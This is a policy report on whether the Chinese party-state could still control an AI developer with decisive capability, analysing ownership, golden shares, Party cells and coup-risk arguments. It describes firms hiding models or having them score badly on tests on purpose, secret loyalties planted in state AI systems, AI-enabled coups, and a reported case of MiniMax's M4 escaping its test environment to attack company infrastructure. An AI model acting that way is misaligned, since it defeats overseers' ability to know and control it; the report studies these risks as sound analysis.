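# Whether the Chinese state would keep its leverage over a firm with decisive AI capability

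## What is being asked, and which firms and state bodies does it concern?

The Chinese party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government bodies, courts, police and army it directs, has many ways to make a technology company obey. It can take a stake in the company, set up a Party organisation among the staff, refuse a licence, stop the founder from leaving the country and, as a last resort, send the police. These methods depend on the state being stronger than the company. That might be only partly true of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer whose systems could assess the economy, find flaws in the country's software or judge the risk of political unrest better than any ministry.

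This report asks whether the Chinese state could still make a firm with decisive AI capability obey an order it would rather refuse. A ministry might order the firm to hand over a copy of its best model, give a state body first use of each new version, or stop serving customers abroad. Officials have discussed a form of this last option with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, meeting them to talk about limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The firm would lose money or independence by complying. The ministry would have the police and the electricity supply behind it, while the firm would have the more capable AI.

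As of December 2026, nobody has shown that any Chinese firm has decisive AI capability. The record therefore covers only firms that the state could still outmatch, and any claim about a firm it could not outmatch is an inference from those cases.

### Leverage and decisive capability

Leverage is the ability to make a firm do what it would otherwise not do, by being able to impose a loss on it or withhold something it needs. A simple inequality captures the idea. Let C be what compliance costs the firm, L the loss the state threatens, and p the probability, in the firm's own estimate, that the state would carry out the threat. A firm that looks only to its own interest complies when

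p × L > C.

If a firm sees a 1 per cent chance of paying a threatened fine of 1 billion yuan, the expected cost is 10 million yuan, which is less than a fine of 50 million yuan that it is sure to pay. The probability p depends on how much the punishment would harm the state, because a ministry that relies on a firm's system has a reason not to close the firm. A firm also has leverage over a ministry whenever the ministry needs something the firm can withhold.

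Decisive AI capability means AI systems that outperform the state's own analysts, security services or economic planners by enough to change who prevails in a dispute. Better performance alone does not meet this definition, since a model might forecast steel output better than every official in Beijing and still not help its owner refuse an order.

The definition compares the firm with three parts of the state: its analysts, its security services and its economic planners. The analysts work in ministries, Party research offices and intelligence agencies, where they judge what a foreign government will do or where protest may break out. A firm ahead of them could anticipate the state's own next move and prepare for it. Such a lead is hard to verify, since political forecasts take months to come true or fail, and a ministry might not notice that it had fallen behind. A lead over the security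 services is easier to verify, because an exploit, a piece of code that uses a software flaw to break into a machine, either works or fails. The firm could use one at once to enter the state's networks or to find weaknesses in the firm's own. A lead over the economic planners would matter mainly because the state would come to depend on the firm's advice. Planners also see tax, customs and bank records that no single firm sees, so a firm with a better model might not forecast more accurately.

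A firm could lead in one of these fields, such as hacking, and lag in others, such as macroeconomic forecasting. Firms' rankings can differ even between much more similar skills. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reported test results in which the M4 model of the Shanghai start-up MiniMax beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, from its Beijing rival Moonshot, at work on whole code repositories (33% against 25%) but lost to it at tasks in a computer terminal (56% against 68%).

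### What a frontier developer is made of

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. The parts of a company that builds one differ in how easily anyone can copy, move or seize them.

The model is a file of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. M4 has 2.74 trillion weights, according to MiniMax. At one byte each, they take up about 2.7 terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. An employee could carry a copy over a border, or a police officer could carry one out of the building, and the original would keep working. Nobody can recall weights once a firm has published them. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) summarises a December 2026 risk policy in which DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, acknowledges that its control over later use weakens on release and that the file does not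 include the safeguards on its own servers. Seizing the weights yields the model as it stood that day, but not its successor.

Compute consists of chips and the power and buildings they need. Nobody can copy a data centre, moving one is slow and conspicuous, and the state can occupy it or cut off its electricity. Compute is also what Chinese developers most lack. MiniMax describes reaching the power limits of several kinds of chip while building M4, and designing the model around a domestic shortage of fast memory so that it would run well on chips from Huawei and from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. A developer in this position depends on two larger Chinese firms for hardware and on the state for much of the underlying infrastructure. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the term "infrastructural statecraft" for this arrangement, in which the authorities plan energy, data-centre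 sites, chips and the supply of graduates together, then invite companies to compete within the system they have built. China's total compute is uncertain. *China's Mythos Moment*, an essay from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that satellite pictures of data centres do not show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

Training data now includes simulated tasks as well as text collected from the internet. Models learn from these tasks by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and developers have to create or obtain the tasks. For M4, MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them, using on the order of a million practice environments. The environment files can be copied as easily as model weights, but keeping the whole system running takes the engineers who built it.

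Those engineers carry tacit knowledge, which is not recorded in any document or code. It goes with them when they move and spreads only as fast as they can teach it. The state can ban researchers from leaving the country or jail them, but that does not give it their skill. Sources disagree on how scarce such people are. Yu calls talent China's trump card and notes that half of the world's top-tier AI researchers in 2025 were born there. ChinaTalk's essay stresses that the country has a limited number of stars, who form a close circle, many with experience overseas. Both can be right, since a count by birthplace includes people who work in California. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate records, provides good evidence that the circle is narrow: of 52 people whom an earlier survey named as leaders of Chinese AI, 16 had worked at Microsoft, most of them in one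 Beijing laboratory.

WireScreen finds that a firm's licences, employees and legally responsible representative belong to an operating company inside China, even where the parent company is in the Cayman Islands.

### The firms and the state bodies

WireScreen identifies five independent start-ups that have pulled ahead of the rest since 2023. Five older and much larger companies, the platforms, also build their own models.

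| Firm | Base | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Start-up of 2023; Liang Wenfeng built it out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | Start-up of 2023 under Yang Zhilin; maker of the Kimi models |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Beijing | Offshoot of Tsinghua University, 2019; maker of the GLM models |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Start-up of 2021 under Yan Junjie; maker of M4 |
| StepFun | Shanghai | Start-up of 2023 under Jiang Daxin, once of Microsoft |
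| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Online retail and cloud group; Qwen models and T-Head chips |
| Tencent | Shenzhen | Owner of the messaging service WeChat; investor in all five start-ups |
| ByteDance | Beijing | Owner of the video service Douyin; Doubao models |
| Baidu | Beijing | Search company; Ernie models |
| Huawei | Shenzhen | Telecoms manufacturer; Ascend AI chips |

On the other side there are at least seven bodies that a developer might have to answer to:

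- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and of public generative AI services.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, including energy and large data-centre projects.
- The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms, software and electronics.
- The Ministry of State Security conducts espionage and counter-espionage.
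- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police.
- The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission and has a Cyberspace Force of its own.

State bodies do not all want the same thing from a strong model. One contributor to ChinaTalk's essay argues that the benefits to the state of giving models away are diffuse (goodwill abroad, trouble for American competitors), while the harm falls on security agencies that do not want to share hacking tools with the world. The export rules that Beijing proposed in October 2026 look like a compromise. They cover 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could keep using Chinese models online, but transferring a model or installing it on servers abroad would be supervised.

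### How far Chinese developers have got

Chinese models trail the leading American ones by an amount that depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), Kimi K3.1 Pro, and looked back to the day when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure deserves some weight because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

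The same thing happened when the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private tests or held-out answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. By 8 December the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). None of that further widening came from the change of test. The top American score rose 7 points in little more than a month, while the top Chinese score rose 1. Huxiu partly blames compute, citing an estimate that DeepSeek has less than a thirty-sixth as much as its leading American competition.

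The Chinese firms' models score close to one another. M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro tie at 47 points on the index, with Zhipu's GLM-5.4 at 42, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max scores one point above Kimi on the repository test. A ministry could therefore replace any one of these developers with another and lose little capability. The rankings cover only firms, so how a Chinese developer compares with the Chinese state, including the Ministry of State Security, has to be inferred from other evidence.

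Most of that evidence concerns hacking, and the standard of comparison is an American model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine, without human steering. Anthropic did not release the model generally. It gave access to a group of large technology companies, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so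 that they could repair their systems first. Since October, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for access to its successors.

In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a risk to Chinese infrastructure in an official article, which *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes as rare. "Mythos-level" has since become a label for any model that is as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie predicted in June that China would have such a model before the end of the year.

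MiniMax's M4 may be close to decisive capability. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma 2026) reports that MiniMax found the model could break published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, discover serious flaws in widely used code, and escape its test environment to attack the company's own infrastructure. The flaws were described only as "numerous", which is hard to compare with the thousands that Anthropic found. Cybersecurity is the field where a Chinese firm is most likely to have begun to rival the state's own specialists, though nobody outside the security ministries knows how good those specialists and their tools are.

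An open-weight model gives its maker no lasting lead over the state, because the ministry can download it too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, and the security services can run GLM-5.3 as freely as anyone else. A lead requires withholding something, and Chinese developers began to do so in late 2026. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. MiniMax has kept some of M4's abilities out of the public version and offers them separately to a limited set of domestic research institutions. Under DeepSeek's new policy, a committee of at least seven, mostly the firm's own staff, must approve releasing the weights of any model that equals or surpasses the best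 open ones. In each case the firm knew what the full model could do before the public did.

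## Why might decisive AI weaken a state's leverage, and why might it not?

A developer that keeps part of a model to itself, as MiniMax has done with M4, knows things about the model that a ministry can learn only by asking or by watching the tests. The argument that state leverage is temporary starts from this gap. As a firm's AI improves, the argument goes, the state will see less of what the firm can do, the firm will foresee and avoid more of the state's punishments, the state will need the firm too much to punish it, and the firm will need fewer people who could refuse to help. The last idea comes mainly from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought on how a few people could seize a country. The opposing argument is that none of this matters much while the firm's computers, employees and founders are in China.

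### How a firm might slip out of control

A firm could weaken the state's leverage by hiding its best model. If a ministry ordered the firm to hand that model over, it could hand over its second best instead, and this would work unless someone in the ministry knew that a better one existed. Outsiders learn what most models can do by using them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that they cannot use a model that is available only to the developer's own staff. Big advances have also tended to need more chips and power, which other companies supply and officials can count. If a firm's AI systems took over the research that improves the next generation, much of the progress could come from better software on the same machines, with no new construction for officials to notice. Official tests might not reveal the progress either, because the firm's leaders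 could have a model score badly on purpose.

A firm that could also predict the state's next move might settle a complaint before it became an investigation, or move money before a court froze it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a chief executive could hide a company's economic power behind subsidiaries, firms owned by allies and misleading accounts, and use political influence to delay any response. They note that complex antitrust cases often take years. Such delays matter less in China, where the Party directs the courts and can act without them. Advance warning also would not by itself put a firm's people and assets beyond the state's reach. A founder in Hangzhou who knew when the police were coming would still have an office, a data centre and probably a family in China when they arrived.

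The state's dependence on the firm would protect the firm even if the state could see everything it did. *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order* (Bradford, 2026) describes technology companies as profit-seeking powers that have also become central assets for governments. A state that punishes such a company damages something it uses. After Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine relied on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. When Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea to attack Russian ships, Musk refused. Even the Pentagon could not change that decision, according to GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. A Chinese ministry could gradually become similarly dependent if each of its departments adopted the best available system and let its older tools and specialists go.

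The state also has leverage through the firm's own employees. To keep a better model secret today, a founder needs engineers to run it, accountants to hide its cost and managers to lie about it. Any of them could go to the police or come under police pressure. If AI systems did this work, the founder might need only a few trusted colleagues.

### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson and colleagues generalize this last point. They argue that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and that the chance these people will refuse limits what the dictator can do. An AI workforce that obeys one person removes that limit. Similarly, a chief executive who replaced the research staff with AI would no longer be limited by the chance that they might refuse.

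They add that very few people may end up controlling the best AI. Frontier development costs were rising about 2.5-fold a year when they wrote, which pushes out smaller developers. If AI then took over AI research, the leader could widen its lead. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. Inside the leading firm, researchers whose work had been automated would no longer have a reason for access to the newest model, but executives still would.

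Those executives would command a great deal of AI labour. The report projects that the largest AI company in 2030 will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. That would equal between 1 million and 10 billion human workers, if AI by then uses computation as efficiently as a brain does. A developer with a thirty-sixth of that compute, which is roughly DeepSeek's position relative to its leading American competition, would have the equivalent of about 28,000 to 280 million workers. A large ministry could match the low end of that range but not the high end.

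This argument assumes AI that surpasses top experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which was far beyond the systems of April 2025. Since then, AI has come closest to that level in hacking, with Mythos. A firm that wanted only to refuse an order would need much less capable AI than one that wanted to seize the state, so the argument may apply to disobedience well before it applies to coups.

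In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan asked why an AI company would be different from arms manufacturers, which do not use the fighter planes they make to overthrow governments. Davidson answered that an arms maker would need soldiers to use its weapons and other suppliers to collude with it, whereas a company with autonomous weapons and a near-monopoly in AI would need neither. Filan also asked why everyone else would not use AI to stop the plotters. The two agreed that other people might, unless the plotters' AI was much better than theirs.

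Much therefore depends on whether access becomes exclusive. Davidson and colleagues concede that the number of frontier developers might grow instead. A dataset of the most expensive models includes four groups for 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since, and DeepSeek got close to the frontier with relatively little compute. Thieves might also spread the weights of the best models. Davidson and colleagues judge these reasons weaker than the reasons to expect concentration. But the evidence from China since then supports the case against concentration, since the leading developers there remain close in capability. A sudden acceleration at one firm could still change that.

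Davidson also thinks a company would find a coup technically harder than a head of state would. The company would have to plant secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve its leaders) in the state's systems and conceal them for years from military auditors and from tests that nobody has invented yet. A head of state can openly order officials to install obedient AI. In China's case, Davidson worries about the head of state rather than a company. He told Filan that the country is at very large risk of a coup by its own executive, because the executive starts from such a strong position.

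Obedient AI could also strengthen the state, which weakens the claim that its leverage is temporary. The leadership would need fewer police officers, censors and clerks, and could punish a firm with less fear that its own staff would hesitate. But AI that replaces people helps whichever side has the better system, and the state would be badly placed if it rented its system from the firm it wanted to punish.

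### The case that control stays decisive

The political scientist Ian Bremmer made an earlier version of the opposing case in a 2021 essay, "The Technopolar Moment". He argued that a handful of technology companies had become sovereigns of digital space because they own its infrastructure and write its rules. Part of his evidence was that after the attack on the US Capitol that January, Facebook and Twitter removed Donald Trump of their own accord, while Congress and the courts could do nothing. But in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, a summary of the essay, he conceded that the servers, data centres, money and people behind cyberspace are all in territory that states control.

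Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied that states would probably prevail. In the extract that Boston Global Forum published as *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), Walt observes that companies owe privileges such as limited liability to governments, that Huawei lost its chip supply because a government blocked the sales, and that states control the legitimate use of force. The Huawei example is weakened by the fact that the company survived and now makes AI chips itself. But Huawei had the support of its home state, which a Chinese developer in a dispute with Beijing would lack.

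By 2025 Bremmer's answer varied by country. His second essay, "The Technopolar Paradox", described a United States in which a few firms increasingly shape public policy and a China in which, as GZERO Media summarises it, the state keeps tight control and technology firms serve the Party's goals. Bremmer and Walt now roughly agree on China, though the firms they had in mind did not have decisive AI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on AI governance, distinguishes the formidable power states keep over markets, infrastructure, supplies and the firms themselves from companies' power to decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Being able to close a laboratory therefore does not guarantee that a government can direct what its researchers invent.

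The argument that the Chinese state would keep control of a Chinese developer rests mostly on physical force. A model can't run without chips and electricity, and the state can send people to the building where it runs. The police can also reach the firm's founders and engineers, as well as their parents and children. Replacing staff with AI would leave fewer potential informers, but it would also make it easier for the state to remove the firm's leadership, because it would have fewer people to arrest.

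The state can also turn to a rival, since several firms could have decisive capability at once. A ministry that could not judge one developer's model could pay another developer to examine it. Davidson told Filan that having two separate labs would provide much of the protection against a coup. He said each lab could check the other's systems for hidden loyalties, and the military could let one lab's AI shut down machines controlled by the other lab's AI. The arrangement fails if one lab is far ahead or if the two collude.

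Force works better for some orders than for others. If a ministry orders a firm to stop serving customers abroad, cutting off the firm's power will stop the service. If it demands a copy of the best model, a raid may succeed, provided the officers know which file to take. Force works least well for an order to give a state body first use of every new version, because the firm can't develop new versions while its data centre is shut down and its researchers are in jail.

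### Leads over analysts, security services and planners

What a firm could do would depend on which part of the state it had outmatched. If it outmatched the state's analysts, it could work out which officials wanted it punished and what concession might satisfy them. It might also be good at persuading them. Davidson recalled a study in which AI comments on Reddit were about as persuasive as those of the best human commenters, but expected AI to become skilled at strategy later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Even a brilliant plan might only delay the firm's punishment.

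A lead over the security services in hacking would probably come sooner, since software can test an attack automatically, and it would help with more of the firm's problems. The firm could keep state hackers out of its network, read the messages of the officials handling its case and find flaws in systems that ministries need. Ministries might also come to depend on it for defence. Bremmer notes that when Russian hackers broke into American government agencies in 2020, Microsoft discovered them before the National Security Agency did. But using such skills against the state would be very dangerous for the firm. It would turn a dispute over an export order into an attack on the government, and hacking would not stop the police from arresting the firm's staff. Davidson and colleagues describe someone hacking an army and using it to take power, but only after the army has widely deployed autonomous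 machines.

A lead over the planners would weaken the state's leverage more slowly. Officials who lost the firm's forecasts could return to older methods and accept worse results for a while, which is less dangerous than having an undefended network. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a more drastic possibility, which it calls outgrowing the state. A company with an AI monopoly grows faster than the rest of the economy until it controls most resources, perhaps without breaking a law. If the company started with 1% of national output and grew 50% a year while everything else grew 5%, it would reach half of the economy in about 13 years. Beijing would almost certainly notice this growth, and could tax the company, split it up or take it over in any of those years.

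### The guardianship dilemma

Beijing could avoid the problem by keeping its developers weak, but then it would fall further behind the United States. Rulers have long had the same problem with armies, because an army strong enough to protect them is also strong enough to threaten them. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that the usual form of this argument is mistaken. A general who overthrows the ruler still has to face the enemy that the army was meant to fight, so a serious outside threat makes a coup less attractive.

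In their model a general of strength A (competence multiplied by resources) faces a palace guard of strength 1, and an attempted coup succeeds with probability A/(A + 1). Whoever commands the army afterwards must beat an outside threat of strength T, which the general does with probability A/(A + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, loyal service is worth b, and attempting a coup costs c. Comparing the two expected payoffs shows that the general stays loyal when

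T ≥ (A/c) × [A/(A + 1) − (b + c)].

If A = 4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, numbers chosen here only as an example, the general is loyal against any threat of 8 or more. With a threat of 2, loyalty is worth 0.33 and a coup 0.43. With a threat of 12, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10, because the general would probably not survive to enjoy the prize.

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always keep the general loyal, sometimes by giving the army less than it needs. The dilemma returns when only the general knows how large the threat is. If the ruler assumes it is small, the army stays loyal but cannot cope with a large threat. But if the ruler funds the army for a large threat and the general can see that the threat is small, the general has the means and the motive for a coup.

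The outside threat to a Chinese developer would be American AI. A known American lead should make the firm more loyal, since a break with Beijing would leave it to face American rivals and sanctions alone. But Beijing's leverage could weaken if the firm could use its systems to judge American progress better than the Party's analysts could. The firm could then exaggerate the threat to get more chips, or notice before the Party did that it no longer needed protection.

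Comparing an AI firm to a general understates the state's difficulty in two ways. The ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model can observe the general's competence and resources, but an AI firm might hide its own. A firm can also refuse an order without taking over the country, so it would not have to defeat the outside threat by itself. On the other hand, no AI developer in China commands armed men as a general does.

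### An illustration in numbers

The earlier inequality, p × L > C, used a single probability for everything that has to happen between defiance and punishment. Splitting that probability shows where AI would make a difference. In this simple model, which is only an illustration, the firm obeys while

p × s × L > G.

p is the chance that the state notices the defiance in time, and s is the chance that it then can and will punish the firm. L is still the threatened loss, and G is what the firm gains by defying. The numbers in the table are invented.

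| Situation | p | s | L | p × s × L | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 20 | Obeys |
| Firm with decisive AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 40 | Defies |
| Same firm, after the state finds a replacement for it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 45 | 40 | Obeys |

In the third case the firm obeys even though the state still misses half of all defiance. With p at 0.5 and G at 40, any s above 0.8 is enough. Better inspection would also work, because raising p to 0.95 while s stays at 0.5 gives 47.5, which is more than G. Harsher penalties are less promising, because L would have to exceed 160, and a founder who already faces prison and the loss of the company has little left to lose.

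The value of s falls when punishment would deprive the state of a capability it cannot replace. It also depends on political will, which can change quickly. Chesterman gives the example of the American controls on exporting the weights of some advanced models, which one administration adopted in January 2025 and the next declined to enforce. Bremmer said of defiant technology founders that "in China, they cut you down", but added, as GZERO Media reports, that China knows it cannot kill its private sector. Both can be true when China has ten developers and Beijing wants to punish one. The quality of the second-best Chinese developer may therefore matter most for s.

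The model leaves out a good deal. It treats p and s as independent, although a ministry that depends on a firm may choose not to investigate it closely. It also treats the firm as one person, when an engineer with a family in Beijing may have much more to lose and much less to gain than an investor in Singapore. Real firms can comply late or in part, which is harder to detect than refusal, and they can threaten the state in return. The state may punish one firm to frighten the others, even when doing so harms its own interests, and this would keep s high even when the firm is valuable. If the state expected p and s to fall, it could also demand shares, board seats and inspection rights before any dispute began, while the firm still had to agree.

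## What do equity stakes, Party cells and licences let the state do today?

Chinese government bodies own shares in several AI developers. Nearly all of China's largest private companies have a Party cell, a Communist Party organisation for employees who are Party members. Developers must complete a government filing before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

Officials can use any of these powers without calling the police. Whether these powers would work on a firm with decisive AI capability depends partly on how much officials have to understand. An official can block a share sale without knowing how a model works, but to block a dangerous training run, the official must know that the firm is planning it and have some idea of what the model will be able to do afterwards.

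### Who owns the developers, and who votes

A Chinese company's register lists its direct shareholders, which are often investment funds. To find out who is behind a fund, a researcher has to look up the fund's investors, then their investors, and multiply the percentages. If a city government owns 40% of a fund that owns 10% of a developer, the city's look-through interest in the developer is 4%. This figure measures the city's share of any rise in the developer's value. The fund's manager usually casts the votes, so the figure does not show who makes the decisions.

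Moonshot's Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. When WireScreen followed the funds back to their owners in August 2026, 18 government bodies turned up, with a combined interest of 18.1%. The national pension reserve has 7.4%, the Shenzhen finance bureau 2.7% and the city government of Yangzhou 1%, while some local offices have as little as 0.1%. Even if all 18 could vote their shares together, founder Yang Zhilin's 51.8% would outvote them. The ownership of the other start-ups varies a good deal:

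| Developer | Founders' holding | State capital |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% (look-through) | National AI fund, 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18 government bodies, 18.1% (look-through) |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | Government bodies, 4.9%; Tsinghua University, 3.5% |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% of shares, but 72.1% of votes when it listed in January | No figure |
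| StepFun | No current figure | Shanghai state investors and others joined in January 2026; no percentages yet |

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports speculation that the state's main chip-investment fund would lead the first round, but Liang provided about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan. A national AI fund added about 980 million. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that all the other investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and got no votes. The AI fund's 0.28% is reportedly the only outside stake with a vote, and it is too small to block anything Liang wants.

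A second funding round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan, or about $92 billion. State-backed investors, including the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the investment bank CICC, took a much larger part than in the first round but still got no votes. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) cites registry filings showing that 31 investors joined a partnership still managed by one of Liang's companies. According to 郑, that company owns only 0.0001% of the partnership but controls its entire 17.3% stake in DeepSeek.

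Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts China Mobile's share of the round at about 7.7%. That comes to roughly 8 billion yuan for 1.3% of DeepSeek. If Liang bought none of the new shares, his stake fell from 81.6% to about 67%.

State-owned companies may have accepted these terms because DeepSeek could turn them away. Demand was so strong that the firm doubled its original target of 50 billion yuan. But if officials had wanted votes, they could have told the state-owned investors, and probably Tencent too, not to invest without them. More likely, Beijing did not think it needed votes to influence DeepSeek.

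State money gives officials leverage over firms that depend on it, and such firms are becoming more common. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital commitments that one data provider tracked in Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. In a joint report in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party said leading Chinese developers were surviving heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. The committees were arguing against American use of Chinese models, but the developers' investor lists support the claims about state funds and state-owned shareholders. An official can withdraw this money without understanding AI. However, the threat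 of withdrawal weakens as a firm succeeds, and a developer with decisive capability would probably have no shortage of private investors.

DeepSeek is also preparing to list in Shanghai and has hired Citic Securities, one of its new state-backed investors, to help. The listing will need approval from the exchange and the securities regulator, which gives officials another chance to set terms.

### Golden shares

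A golden share is a small state holding, usually about 1%, with special rights attached. Chinese leaders proposed the system in 2013 as a way to give up majority stakes in state media companies without losing control of them, according to *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* (Almén and Carlsson, 2025). Officials later applied it to private internet companies that the state had never owned.

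Weibo, a microblogging service, has to describe its golden share to American investors because it is listed in New York. According to its *Form 20-F* for 2025, an investor called WangTouTongDa paid 10.7 million yuan in April 2020 for 1% of Weimeng, the operating company that holds Weibo's main licences. The investor may appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. Weibo describes the investor only as a third party, but Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* traces the money to an investment fund that the CAC set up.

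Weibo can't easily get rid of the state's investor, which owns 1% of Weimeng, because the investor hasn't signed a contract that assigns its votes to Weibo or lets Weibo buy its shares at any time. Four employees of Weibo or its parent company own the other 99% on paper, and they have signed contracts that do both.

The director presumably sees all board papers. The other two directors can outvote this director on most matters, but not on those the veto covers. To use the veto, an official needs only to read a post or find out who a new investor is. The published terms do not mention Weibo's recommendation algorithms or its research.

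Other golden shares follow a similar pattern. A state-owned company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese entity in 2021 and appointed an official, Wu Shugang, as one of three directors, with authority over content on its Chinese platforms. In January 2023 the CAC's fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over content on its video site and web browser, the NZ Herald reported. The newspaper added that the rights in many of these deals were unclear, although the media regulator had advised state investors in 2016 to demand a board seat and the right to review content.

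Kai von Carnap, a researcher at the University of Trier, writes that nobody has a definitive count of golden shares, but that analysts believe there are few, mainly at influential internet firms whose content and data the state wants to control. One person whom Almén and Carlsson interviewed thought a single board seat made little difference because it was one voice among several. That is fair for ordinary votes, but a veto over new funding does make a difference, because a developer constantly needs money to pay for chips.

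The state can also undo a sale after the fact without owning any shares in the firm. In April 2026 its economic planning agency ordered the American company Meta to unwind its roughly $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, as Hogue-Spears notes in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

### Party cells

The Party's constitution requires a cell in any organisation with three or more Party members, including private companies. The Party organisation takes part in major business decisions in a state-owned company. In a private one, its job is to promote Party policy, oversee compliance with the law and lead bodies such as the trade union, but it has no veto and no vote on the board.

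Almén and Carlsson point out that the Party's constitution binds Party members, not companies, so a private firm can refuse to give its cell a say in running the business. A company's articles of association do bind it, and the Party could press firms to write a role for the cell into them. Lin and Milhaupt, whose work Almén and Carlsson review, found that only about 6% of listed private companies had adopted Party-building provisions between 2015 and 2018, compared with almost 90% of listed state-owned ones. They interpret the private cases mainly as a show of loyalty.

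Estimates of the share of private companies with Party cells range from under half to over 90%, largely because they count different companies. The Party's Organisation Department reported 73.1% for 2017. The All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, a Party-led business association, surveyed 3,973 private firms and found that 48.3% had cells in 2018, according to MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector*.

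The 73.1% figure probably leaves out most small firms. The Organisation Department counted 1.87 million cells that year, which is 73.1% of about 2.6 million companies, but China had 15.6 million private firms in 2018. The cells would cover only about 12% of those firms, or somewhat more if small firms share a cell, as Asia Times says some do. The federation's survey must therefore also over-represent larger firms.

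The highest figures are for the largest companies. The federation found cells in 92.4% of China's top 500 private firms. Von Carnap gives a similar figure for a much wider group, writing that rates "average above 90 percent" across sectors, with 1.6 million cells in private companies in 2023. But 1.6 million is the official total for all companies, not just private ones, and would be far too few to cover 90% of private firms.

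The top-500 figure is probably the better guide for an AI developer. Among firms without a cell, 84% say they employ too few Party members to form one, but a developer with a few hundred graduates of leading universities will almost certainly have the three needed for a cell. Its founder may well not be a member. Of the 52 leaders of Chinese AI in the survey that WireScreen used, only seven were Party members, and only one of those was a chief executive.

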